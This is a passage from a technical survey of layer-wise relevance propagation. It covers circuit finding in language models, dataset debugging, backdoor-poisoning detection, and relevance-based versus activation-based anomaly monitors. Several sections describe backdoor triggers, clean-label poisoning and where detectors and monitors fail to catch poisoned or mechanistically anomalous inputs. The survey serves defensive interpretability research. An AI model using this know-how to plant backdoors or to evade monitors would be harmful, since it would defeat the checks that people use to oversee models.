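The result is weaker evidence against AttnLRP than the SST correlations suggest. On the longer reviews, skipping softmax barely changed the correlation. Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard, because on those reviews it scored less than half as well as either LRP variant in the deletion test. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", removing one word may change little because the other remains, so leave-one-out can give both a low score. But the dependence on grouping is a defect whichever standard is used, since the network computes the same function under either grouping.

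### One rule per operation

Writing LRP code for each new architecture is laborious. The standard AttnLRP software supports only certain model families and needs an adapted copy of each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of whole layers. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward, so any architecture built from operations it covers needs no new code.

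The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For *c* = *a* + *b*, both derivatives are 1 whatever the inputs were, so the software doesn't keep *a* and *b*, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches operations from which it can recover the missing values. It then recomputes *a* and *b*, divides the relevance between them and passes the shares along the path it has already followed.

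Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures, including speech models and Mamba, a language model design without attention. In a faithfulness test on VGG, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and a specialised LRP library scored 1.69. The two did equally well on a vision transformer. On reading questions, the token it rated most relevant was correct 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

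High coverage means that nearly every operation has a rule, but that rule may not be the right one. For example, Lee and Millan Arias illustrate addition with a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values, which is the formula Bach and colleagues used as a counterexample. For 3 + (−1) = 2, it gives 1.5 and 0.5, while LRP-0 gives 3 and −1. Working with single operations also doesn't remove the grouping problem, because the graph records products in the order the programmer wrote them.

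### Finding the components behind a behaviour

Inside language models, LRP has a use that doesn't involve maps of the input. Researchers who want to know which components cause a behaviour often use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measure the change in the output. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output measure *L*:

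effect ≈ (a_second − a_first) · ∂L/∂a

Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, replaces the gradient with *ρ*, the component's relevance per unit of activation:

effect ≈ (a_second − a_first) · ρ, where R = a · ρ

The test of RelP used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", with the names swapped in the second prompt. The table shows the correlation with true activation patching, first for the gradient and then for RelP. In the table, "running sum" means the signal that skip connections carry from layer to layer.

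| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.23 → 0.55 |

Across eight models, RelP was better in 23 of 24 comparisons. It used LRP-0 in the linear layers and no special rule for attention, so the gain must come from how it handles normalisation, activation functions and, in some models, gates that multiply two signals. It takes no more computation than attribution patching, which needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The results were much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than on the smaller Qwen2 model.

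Model size alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B, this time with frozen attention weights, to find the neurons the model uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, and switching them off removed most of it.

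RelP's scores are still estimates. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use them only to pick candidates for the same grammatical task, then test those candidates by changing the neurons' activations. In Pythia-1b, they narrowed the main mechanism down to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, show why the test matters. They used LRP to pick the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B that should most increase the score of the correct French translation. When they changed some of these neurons one at a time, several lowered the score, and the effects of pairs depended on how strongly they changed each neuron.

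*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) combines each neuron's relevance across the tokens of a text into one number, much as a concept relevance vector sums a channel over positions. It uses these numbers to look for neurons that LLaMA2-7B needs for a particular language. Switching off the "Vietnamese" neurons reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37% to 22%, while switching off neurons chosen by activation had no such effect. But English accuracy also fell, from 46% to 35%, and switching off the "Chinese" neurons harmed performance on the Chinese test less than switching off an equal number of random ones.

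## Can relevance maps reveal faults across a whole dataset?

Comparing the relevance maps of many images can reveal faults that are easy to miss in single maps. Researchers have used this to find misleading features in training data, sort a network's errors by cause and pick out poisoned images. It works well when the fault is simple and affects a sizable share of the images, but often fails when the fault is rare or subtle. A person usually has to interpret the results.

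### The horse classifier and the source tag

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gets the right answers by relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany them. An ordinary test may not expose this reliance, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same feature.

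The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). They compared two classifiers on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, a dataset of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics of small image patches to a linear classifier. The other was a convolutional network. The two had similar average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, at 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

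The LRP maps showed the network's relevance on the horse and rider, but much of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a copyright mark from a horse-themed picture website. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing this.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures to confirm what the maps suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the network's output. The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water around them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

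### Spectral relevance analysis

Looking through maps one by one is impractical for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the maps of one class so that a person only has to inspect a few groups:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size by adding up the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
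3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Inspect the images in any group that stands apart.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Let *w_ij* be 1 if maps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has. The method computes the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

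The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose three maps are all linked to one another, and two other maps are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If a weak link with a strength of 0.1 joins the groups, the second eigenvalue rises only to about 0.08. A few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap, therefore suggest that the maps form that many nearly separate groups. (In their experiments, the researchers used a rescaled version of *L*.)

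SpRAy separated the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders, source tags in upright photographs, source tags in wide photographs, and hurdles with other riding equipment. Clustering the photographs themselves did not isolate the tag, because it grouped pictures with similar scenes and colours. The network's horse maps formed a single connected group.

SpRAy also exposed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected the relevance maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so their software had padded the photographs by copying the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this often produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom, and in one small cluster of maps the relevance was concentrated on these strips. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, followed by random plain colours and then sky blue. Adding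 sky-blue strips to pictures of other things raised their aeroplane score.

These edits are stronger evidence than the maps. The researchers had used the αβ rule with α = 2, and Sixt and colleagues found in their tests that maps from this rule hardly depended on the class. A cluster is best treated as a hypothesis about what the network uses and tested by changing the images.

### SpRAy under harder conditions

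Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on networks trained on small, heavily biased datasets. One dataset had 1,000 watermarked images of faces, half of them smiling. The watermark was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In another version of the dataset, only one class was biased. The researchers used SpRAy to label each image by its misleading feature, because many methods for repairing a biased network need such labels.

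| Images | Misleading feature | Share of SpRAy's labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, both versions | Background brightness | 82–100% in every group |
| Smiling faces, both classes biased | Boldness of the watermark | 99% in the large groups, 20% and 58% in the small ones |
| Smiling faces, one class biased | Boldness of the watermark | No usable labels |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable labels |
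| Breast cancer tissue, both classes biased | Colour cast of each hospital's images | 73% and 99.6% in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| Breast cancer tissue, one class biased | Colour cast of each hospital's images | 65–99.8% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63–97% |

SpRAy labelled 30 of the non-smiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did. This is a poor result, since SpRAy became known for finding a similar feature, a tag in pictures of horses. However, that tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures. Here every picture had a watermark, its boldness varied continuously, and the exceptions made up 2% of each class.

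Even the good results took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions, with similar maps close together, and outlined the groups by hand. They also had to try many settings, the most important being the layer they took the relevance from. An intermediate layer worked best for background brightness, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. Maps that made sense to a person did not necessarily cluster well. The researchers knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

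Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have revealed other features that the networks had learned to use. SpRAy grouped the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of some healthy samples, and the blond-hair images by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether the networks used these features.

Wrong labels can make a repair harmful. One repair method, RR-ClArC, retrains a network to be less sensitive to the misleading feature. On the follicle images, it raised the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and feature from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. But on one version of the squares, it did better with SpRAy's labels than with the correct ones. Such reversals suggest the comparison is noisy, since in most datasets the researchers had only two images of each rare combination to choose settings with.

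Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent repair method, doesn't need these labels and came first in six of nine comparisons. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the true class has also changed. With four altered versions of each image, a dataset of 1,000 images would require 4,000 judgements. In the experiments, a second network trained on unbiased data replaced the expert.

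### Sorting known errors by cause

Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (HUDD) has an easier task, because it starts with images that engineers already know the network gets wrong. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with IEE, which makes car sensors, and describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). Car safety standards require engineers to identify the conditions under which a system is unsafe, and engineers can miss rare ones if average accuracy is good. For example, a gaze detector may fail when the driver's head is turned so far that one eye is barely visible, but a test set may contain few such images.

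For each misclassified image, HUDD computes the relevance of every neuron in a hidden layer. Unlike a concept relevance vector, the result keeps each neuron's position. HUDD then measures the distance between every pair of images and clusters them, starting with one cluster per image and repeatedly merging similar clusters. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more would not make them much more uniform. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most uniform clusters.

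Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022), in *HUDD*, report results for six networks. They assume that an engineer looks at five images from each cluster instead of every misclassified image:

| Task | Misclassified images | Clusters | Share to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
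| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |

To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they used simulated images with known settings, such as head angle. In 57% to 100% of the clusters, depending on the network, at least one setting had no more than half the variance it had in the whole test set. Some clusters contained gaze angles near the border between two classes. Another contained closed eyes, for which the gaze detector had no class.

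HUDD can also select new, unlabelled images for retraining whose relevance maps resemble those in a cluster. Retraining on these images raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. This improved accuracy more than retraining on the same number of randomly chosen images, or on misclassified images from a subset of the new data.

The inspection figures are only an estimate of the effort saved, because Fahmy and colleagues had not yet tested HUDD with engineers. A trait shared by the images in a cluster also may not be the cause of the errors. Even if every image in a cluster shows a head turned to the left, the network may handle most such heads correctly.

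In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that an engineer might notice the turned head but not that the errors also depend on the angle of the light. Their extension of HUDD uses a simulator to generate more images like those in a cluster, including some the network gets right. It then learns a rule that separates the errors from the correct answers, such as a head turned by more than 60 degrees with light from above 45 degrees. Accuracy dropped by up to 80% under the conditions these rules described. The extension requires a simulator that can produce realistic versions of the inputs.

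### Finding poisoned training images

If an attacker has poisoned a class with a backdoor trigger, the network should process the altered images differently from the clean ones. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses this difference to split a class in two by running k-means on the activations of the last hidden layer. K-means assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, apply k-means to LRP maps instead of activations.

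Researchers trained a small network on German traffic signs after adding a yellow-green sticker of 3 by 3 pixels to some 50 km/h signs and labelling them as 80 km/h signs. Because the sticker's position varied, they compared relevance maps by the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which depends on the distances between relevant pixels rather than on where those pixels are in the picture. A sticker that produces a compact spot of relevance therefore gives a similar map wherever it is.

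| Poisoned share of the class | Activations: poison caught | Activations: clean images flagged | LRP maps: poison caught | LRP maps: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 91% | 3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 15% | 99% | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 96% | 14% | 93% | 0% |
| 5% | 21% | 40% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46% | 0% | 46% |

Clustering the raw pixels caught only about half of the poisoned images when they made up 33% of the class. At 5%, clustering LRP maps worked far better than clustering activations, but at 2% both methods missed every poisoned image. The attack still worked every time at that level. The likely reason for the misses is that k-means always makes two groups, even when no images are poisoned. With so few poisoned images, it split the clean ones nearly in half. The method also assumes that the defender already knows which class is suspect.

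A stealthier attack leaves all the labels correct. The attacker distorts some images of the target class so that their normal features are harder to learn, then adds the sticker. When the poisoned share was 5%, LRP maps caught 96% of these images and activations caught 84%. At 2%, both methods caught all of them but also flagged about 45% of the clean images.

Activations detected more poisoned images than LRP maps did when the sticker was faint. With a third of the class poisoned and a sticker that changed the brightness by 64 out of 255, activations detected 90% of the poisoned images and LRP maps detected 74%. At a change of 32, the figures were 74% and 58%, though the attack itself worked only 26% of the time at that level. LRP maps flagged fewer clean images in both cases. Schulth and colleagues' conclusion that their method is consistently better is therefore too strong.

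The researchers also changed two things at once, replacing activations with relevance and the usual distance with one that ignores position. The gains may come partly or entirely from the new distance. That distance is slow to compute, because the time grows with the square of the number of relevant pixels, so they suggest using activations for a first check.

### Anomaly detectors that are right for the wrong reason

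Anomaly detectors can themselves be Clever Hans predictors. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, examined three common types that learn what normal images look like:

- A kernel density estimator scores an image by its distances to the training images, with the nearest ones counting most.
- An autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it. The score is the squared difference between the two.
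- A deep one-class model uses a neural network to turn the image into a list of features and measures how far this list is from zero, where normal images should lie.

They explained each score by rewriting the detector as a small network and passing the score back through it with rules from deep Taylor decomposition. All three detectors measure a squared distance, which is a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's relevance is its own term. In the autoencoder, for example, a pixel's relevance is its squared reconstruction error.

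One of their test collections, MVTec, has photographs of products and materials in which every defect is marked pixel by pixel. They could therefore compare how well a detector found the defective images with how well its relevance matched the defects:

Clever Hans score = AUROC − cosine similarity between relevance and marked defect

On toothbrushes, the deep one-class model had an AUROC of 96% but a similarity of only about 20%, for a score of 76. On wood, the kernel density estimator reached an AUROC of 95%, but most of the relevance fell on the grain rather than on the real defect, small holes. On bottles, the autoencoder also reached 95%, but its relevance fell on fine details near the edge rather than on a large contamination in the middle.

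A detector can have a high Clever Hans score without having this problem. If it guesses, its AUROC is 50%, and if its relevance also misses the defects completely, its score is 50 even though it can't tell defective items from normal ones. The toothbrush, wood and bottle results are stronger evidence of the problem because the AUROC was high.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these faults mainly to the design of the detectors, whereas the horse classifier's fault came from its training data. When images have many pixels, the distances between pairs of images become nearly equal. The kernel density estimator then gives almost the same weight to every training image, and its score is close to the squared distance from the average image. Strong wood grain can add more to that distance than a few small holes. The autoencoder, by contrast, may reconstruct a defect well and normal details badly.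 Combining the detectors gave better results than using them individually.

A relevance-based detector that measures distances between long lists of relevance values could have the same weakness as the kernel density estimator. If so, even a high AUROC would not prove that the detector responds to how the network mishandles an input.

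## Why might a mishandled input have unusual relevance?

Relevance-based detectors rely on the hypothesis that when a network reaches a class in an unusual way, LRP will also divide the class score in an unusual way, even if the score itself looks normal. Simple examples support this. But LRP computes relevance from the network's activations and fixed weights, so relevance contains no information that the activations lack, and a detector could use the activations directly.

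### An untypical route to a typical score

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier usually gets its logit of 6 for "stop" from the red border and the lettering. If it gets the same 6 from a pattern of leaves, the relevance map looks unusual even though the score is ordinary.

Samek, Binder and colleagues' 2015 deletion study gave an early hint that relevance could help identify mishandled inputs. They also investigated whether properties of heatmaps could indicate how well a network performs when there are no labels. A deletion test can be run without labels because it can start from whatever class the network predicts. However, it assesses a network over many images, while a detector has to judge a single input.

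Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, trace such a route through a network. They start at the predicted class's output neuron and find the smallest set of incoming connections that supplies a chosen share of its sum, such as half. They then do the same for each neuron those connections come from, until they reach the pixels. They merge the results for all correctly classified training images of a class to get that class's path. In a small digit classifier, the paths of two digits overlapped by about 50% on average. The overlap was about 60% for 5 and 8, which look alike, and about 35% between 1 and the other digits. Adversarial images tended to use connections outside the path of the class the network predicted.

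Researchers now study a more general version of the hypothesis under the name mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag outputs that come from abnormal internal processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a backdoored classifier that can answer "airplane" because of the features of an aeroplane or because of a checkerboard trigger. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that detecting the difference may not require fully understanding either mechanism.

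### Building a detector

The general recipe for a relevance-based detector has four steps:

1. Run LRP on correctly classified training inputs and store the relevance at a chosen layer, often as concept relevance vectors.
2. For each class, fit a model of what these vectors usually look like. The simplest model is their average.
3. Run LRP on the new input, starting from the predicted class, and measure how far its relevance is from that class's model.
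4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold, for example one that accepts 95% of normal inputs.

A single average is a poor model if the network has several normal ways to recognise a class. In a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore describe each class *k* by several clusters:

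p_k(ν) = Σ_i λ_i · N(ν; μ_i, C_i)

Here *ν* is a concept relevance vector and *N* is a multivariate normal distribution. The centre *μ_i* of each cluster is a prototype, *C_i* describes the cluster's spread, and *λ_i* is its share of the class. For example, flamingos photographed from different distances can have different prototypes. An input is suspicious if *p_k(ν)* is low for the predicted class. The difference *ν − μ_i* shows which channels the network used more or less than usual. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the method to networks that outline or locate objects.

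Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing* that an adversarial input is probably typical of its true class but anomalous for its predicted class. This is a good reason to compare an input with its predicted class rather than with the whole training set. Chhetri and colleagues instead measure the distance to the nearest class centre, whichever class that is, so their detector could miss this mismatch.

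The small network from the earlier sections shows the recipe at work. Suppose a class has five training inputs: (1, 2), (0.8, 2), (1.2, 2), (1, 1.8) and (1, 2.2). Their scores range from 1.7 to 2.3. Their average LRP-0 relevance is (−1, 3), and none of them is more than 0.3 away from it, so 0.3 can serve as the threshold. Now compare the first training input with a new one:

| Input | Score | LRP-0 relevance | Hidden activations |
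|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | (−1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 2 | (−4, 6) | (8, 6) |

A detector that uses only the score cannot separate the two. The relevance of (4, 4) is about 4.2 from the class average, far above the threshold, so a relevance-based detector flags it. The flag means that the network reached its score in an unusual way, but the answer may still be correct.

### Relevance adds no information

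The hidden activations separate the two inputs just as well. The training inputs' activations lie within 0.45 of their average, (3, 1), while (8, 6) is about 7.1 away from it.

In any network, a layer's activations determine everything above that layer, including the logits and, for a given rule and starting class, the relevance that LRP passes back down. Two inputs with the same activations at a layer therefore have the same relevance there, so the best possible detector built on a layer's relevance can't beat the best one built on its activations.

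Practical detectors fall well short of the best possible, because they fit simple models to a limited number of examples. Relevance could still help them by discarding or shrinking activations that had little effect on the decision. How much it can change depends on the layer. In the last hidden layer, the LRP-0 relevance of neuron *j* for class *c* is:

R_j = a_j · w_jc

The weights are the same for every input, so for a given class this only changes the units in which one measures each activation. Some detectors are immune to such a change. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard choice, measures how far an input is from the average relative to the normal spread and correlations of the values:

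d² = (a − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ)

Rescaling the activations also rescales their mean *μ* and covariance *C*, and these effects cancel in the Mahalanobis distance. The distance is therefore the same for activations and relevance, as long as none of the weights is zero. Relevance can make a difference only if the detector depends on the scale of each activation, as Euclidean distance does, or if it uses an earlier layer, where relevance also depends on which neurons above are active. Because z+ relevance depends less on the decision as it is propagated toward the pixels, the best layer to use may be a few layers below the output.

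Chhetri and colleagues do use the last hidden layer. Their detector adds up the relevance from all classes:

r_j = Σ_c (a_j w_jc / z_c) · y_c

Here *z_c* is the logit of class *c* and *y_c* is the network's prediction for it. If the predictions are also logits, *z_c* and *y_c* cancel, and the relevance is the activation times a constant. The relevance of the biases would then be the same for every input. But Chhetri and colleagues report that bias relevance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs well, so they presumably start from probabilities or some other quantity. Even then, the relevance is a function of the activations.

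Detectors based on gradients provide a warning. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, examined one called GradNorm, whose score simplifies to two factors:

score = Σ_j |a_j| · Σ_c |1/K − p_c|

The first factor is the total size of the activations in the last hidden layer. The second measures how far the probabilities *p_c* of the *K* classes are from being equal. Neither requires a gradient. On six pairings of small-image datasets, the second factor alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for the full score. This gap is smaller than the variation between pairings, but the gradient brought no visible benefit. Relevance-based detectors may do better because they keep a whole vector instead of one number, but they need to be compared with equally simple alternatives.

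Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared activations with attributions more directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. Their detectors were meant to identify which way of answering a model was using, some from activations and others from component effects estimated by attribution patching. Tasks that were easy with one kind of data were usually easy with the other, as one would expect if both carry much the same information. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

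### Monitoring activations instead

Activation-based monitors use the same method without the backward pass. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record the on/off pattern of ReLU neurons in a late layer for each correctly classified training image. The monitor raises a warning if a new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than a chosen number of neurons.

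Allowing more differences before flagging an input reduces false alarms but misses more errors. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of images. A monitor that required an exact match flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were errors, so it caught about 69% of all errors. Allowing two differences cut the flagged share to 0.6%, of which 31.7% were errors, but the monitor then caught only about 16% of all errors.

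On–off patterns are coarse, so this monitor would miss the difference between (1, 2) and (4, 4) in the small network, where both inputs turn on both hidden neurons. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives that use the activation values. One clusters the activations of each class, draws a box around every cluster, and accepts only inputs that fall inside a box. The other gives each neuron an interval that covers about 95% of its normal values, then counts how many neurons stay within their intervals. Either would flag (4, 4). The paper combines the two by computing separate intervals for each cluster. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) is a more recent paper on such monitors.

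These monitors can also ignore neurons that matter little to the decision. For a traffic-sign network, Cheng and colleagues used the gradient to find the quarter of a layer's neurons with the largest effect on the "stop sign" output, and monitored only those. An input's path through a network can also be traced without relevance. *Cluster Paths* (2025) groups the activations in each layer into clusters and records the sequence of clusters an input passes through. Unfamiliar inputs tend to follow rare or unique sequences.

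### What relevance discards

Dreyer and colleagues argue that relevance is more informative about a class than activations are because it filters out irrelevant activations, and it was better at spotting outliers in their tests. For example, suppose the small network had a third hidden neuron with a weight of zero to the output, and this neuron responded to background texture, varying between 0 and 20 on normal inputs. A detector that uses the plain distance between activations could miss the gap of 7.1 between (3, 1) and (8, 6) because the third neuron varies so much more. That neuron's relevance is always zero, so it would not obscure the gap in a detector that uses relevance. However, a detector that measures each neuron's activation against its normal spread would also solve most of the problem.

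Filtering can also remove the only sign of a problem. Suppose the third neuron responds to fur and is off for every training image. If its activation jumps to 20 on a photograph of a dog, the change appears in the activations but not in the relevance.

This loss can matter in real networks. The last hidden layer of a classifier usually has more neurons than there are classes, so its activations can change in some directions without changing any logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *ViM* that these directions help to detect unfamiliar inputs. A score based on how much of the activation vector lies in them separated pictures of textures from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 95.5%, higher than the scores they tested that used only logits or probabilities. It did worse on photographs of plants and animals, where the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. Wang and colleagues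 therefore combine the logits with a related measure of unusual activations. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also notes that this measure uses information that the logits lose.

Relevance retains more information about the hidden layer than the logits do. Increasing both hidden activations by 5, from (3, 1) to (8, 6), leaves the score unchanged because the increases cancel, but the neurons' relevance changes from (3, −1) to (8, −6). LRP suppresses neurons with weak connections to the predicted class but keeps strong contributions that offset each other.

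Discarding the right features could greatly improve detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used examples of the unfamiliar inputs to choose which directions in the activations to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar input made detection worse for others. LRP selects features by their effect on the predicted class, and these may not be the ones that make an input unfamiliar. Chhetri and colleagues recover some of the discarded information by multiplying their score by the total activation of the least relevant neurons.

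Good explanations don't guarantee good outlier detection. *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020) compared several networks that classify images by their similarity to training examples, and the one with the best LRP explanations was not the best at detecting outliers.

### Failures that should leave relevance normal

If the network misreads an input through its usual features, the hypothesis predicts that the relevance will look normal and give no warning. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Relevance at the layer that produces these features is a function of them, so it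 would probably do no better.

Dreyer and colleagues found a similar failure in PCX. An ImageNet network labelled a blurry photograph from an unrelated dataset as a Windsor tie, and PCX accepted the photograph as normal. Many training images of ties had low resolution, so the network had learned to use blur as evidence for the class. A prediction based on blur therefore matched a prototype.

A misleading feature can become part of the relevance pattern that is normal for a class. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic feature of the prototype was a Chinese watermark, so a watermarked picture of something else could pass as a typical carton. Similarly, for the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, a tagged sports car might have much the same relevance as a tagged horse. Backdoors can also go undetected if the poisoned images are among those used to build the detector.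 The network classifies these images "correctly" according to their false labels, so the trigger may get a prototype of its own.

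## Can relevance flag inputs unlike the training data?

Relevance can often flag out-of-distribution inputs, but not consistently better than simpler scores. PCX, the detector built on prototypes, clearly beat the standard methods on networks trained on bird photographs. On two other image collections, it fell slightly behind a score that uses only the logits. Relevance-based detectors also differ from other detectors in several ways, so a good result doesn't prove that relevance caused it.

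### Relevance against activations in PCX

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the mixture of normal distributions that PCX fits to each class works better with relevance than with activations. For each of seven animal families, such as cats or snakes, they picked eight ImageNet classes at random as the known ones and five others from the same family as outliers. They fitted a mixture with eight prototypes to the known classes and measured how well its likelihood separated the two groups. They repeated this seven times per family. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the layers of each network:

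| Vector | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Gradient times input | 70.4% | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 66.2% | 74.8% | 73.5% |
| LRP composite (LRP-ε and z+) | 65.6% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Mean activation | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
| Maximum activation | 54.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% |

LRP-ε beat mean activation by 15 to 23 points, with standard errors of at most 0.5 points. It also did better on images of the known classes, where the best-matching prototype belonged to the right class for 56% to 71% of images, compared with 25% to 42% for mean activation and 12.5% for guessing.

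The advantage isn't specific to LRP. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, gradient times input came within half a point of LRP-ε, as expected, since the two methods are nearly the same on ReLU networks when ε is small. EfficientNet-B0 uses a smooth activation function instead, so the two can differ, and LRP-ε led by 10 points there.

The test may overstate how much relevance would help with inputs from classes absent from the training data. The networks had been trained to recognise all the outlier classes, so each class had its own output neuron. If the backward pass starts at that neuron, the relevance vector partly reveals which class the network predicted. Suppose "lion" depends only on the first of two hidden neurons and "leopard" only on the second, both with a weight of 1. A lion with activations of (3, 2.9) and a leopard with (2.9, 3) are only 0.14 apart, but their relevance vectors, (3, 0) and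 (0, 3), are 4.2 apart. An animal outside the training data has no output neuron of its own, so the backward pass has to start from a known class and no longer provides this extra separation.

### PCX on unfamiliar datasets

Dreyer and colleagues also tested PCX on images from unrelated datasets, mainly scenes and textures. The strongest competitor was often the energy score, which combines all the logits *f_c* into one number:

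energy score = log Σ_c exp(f_c)

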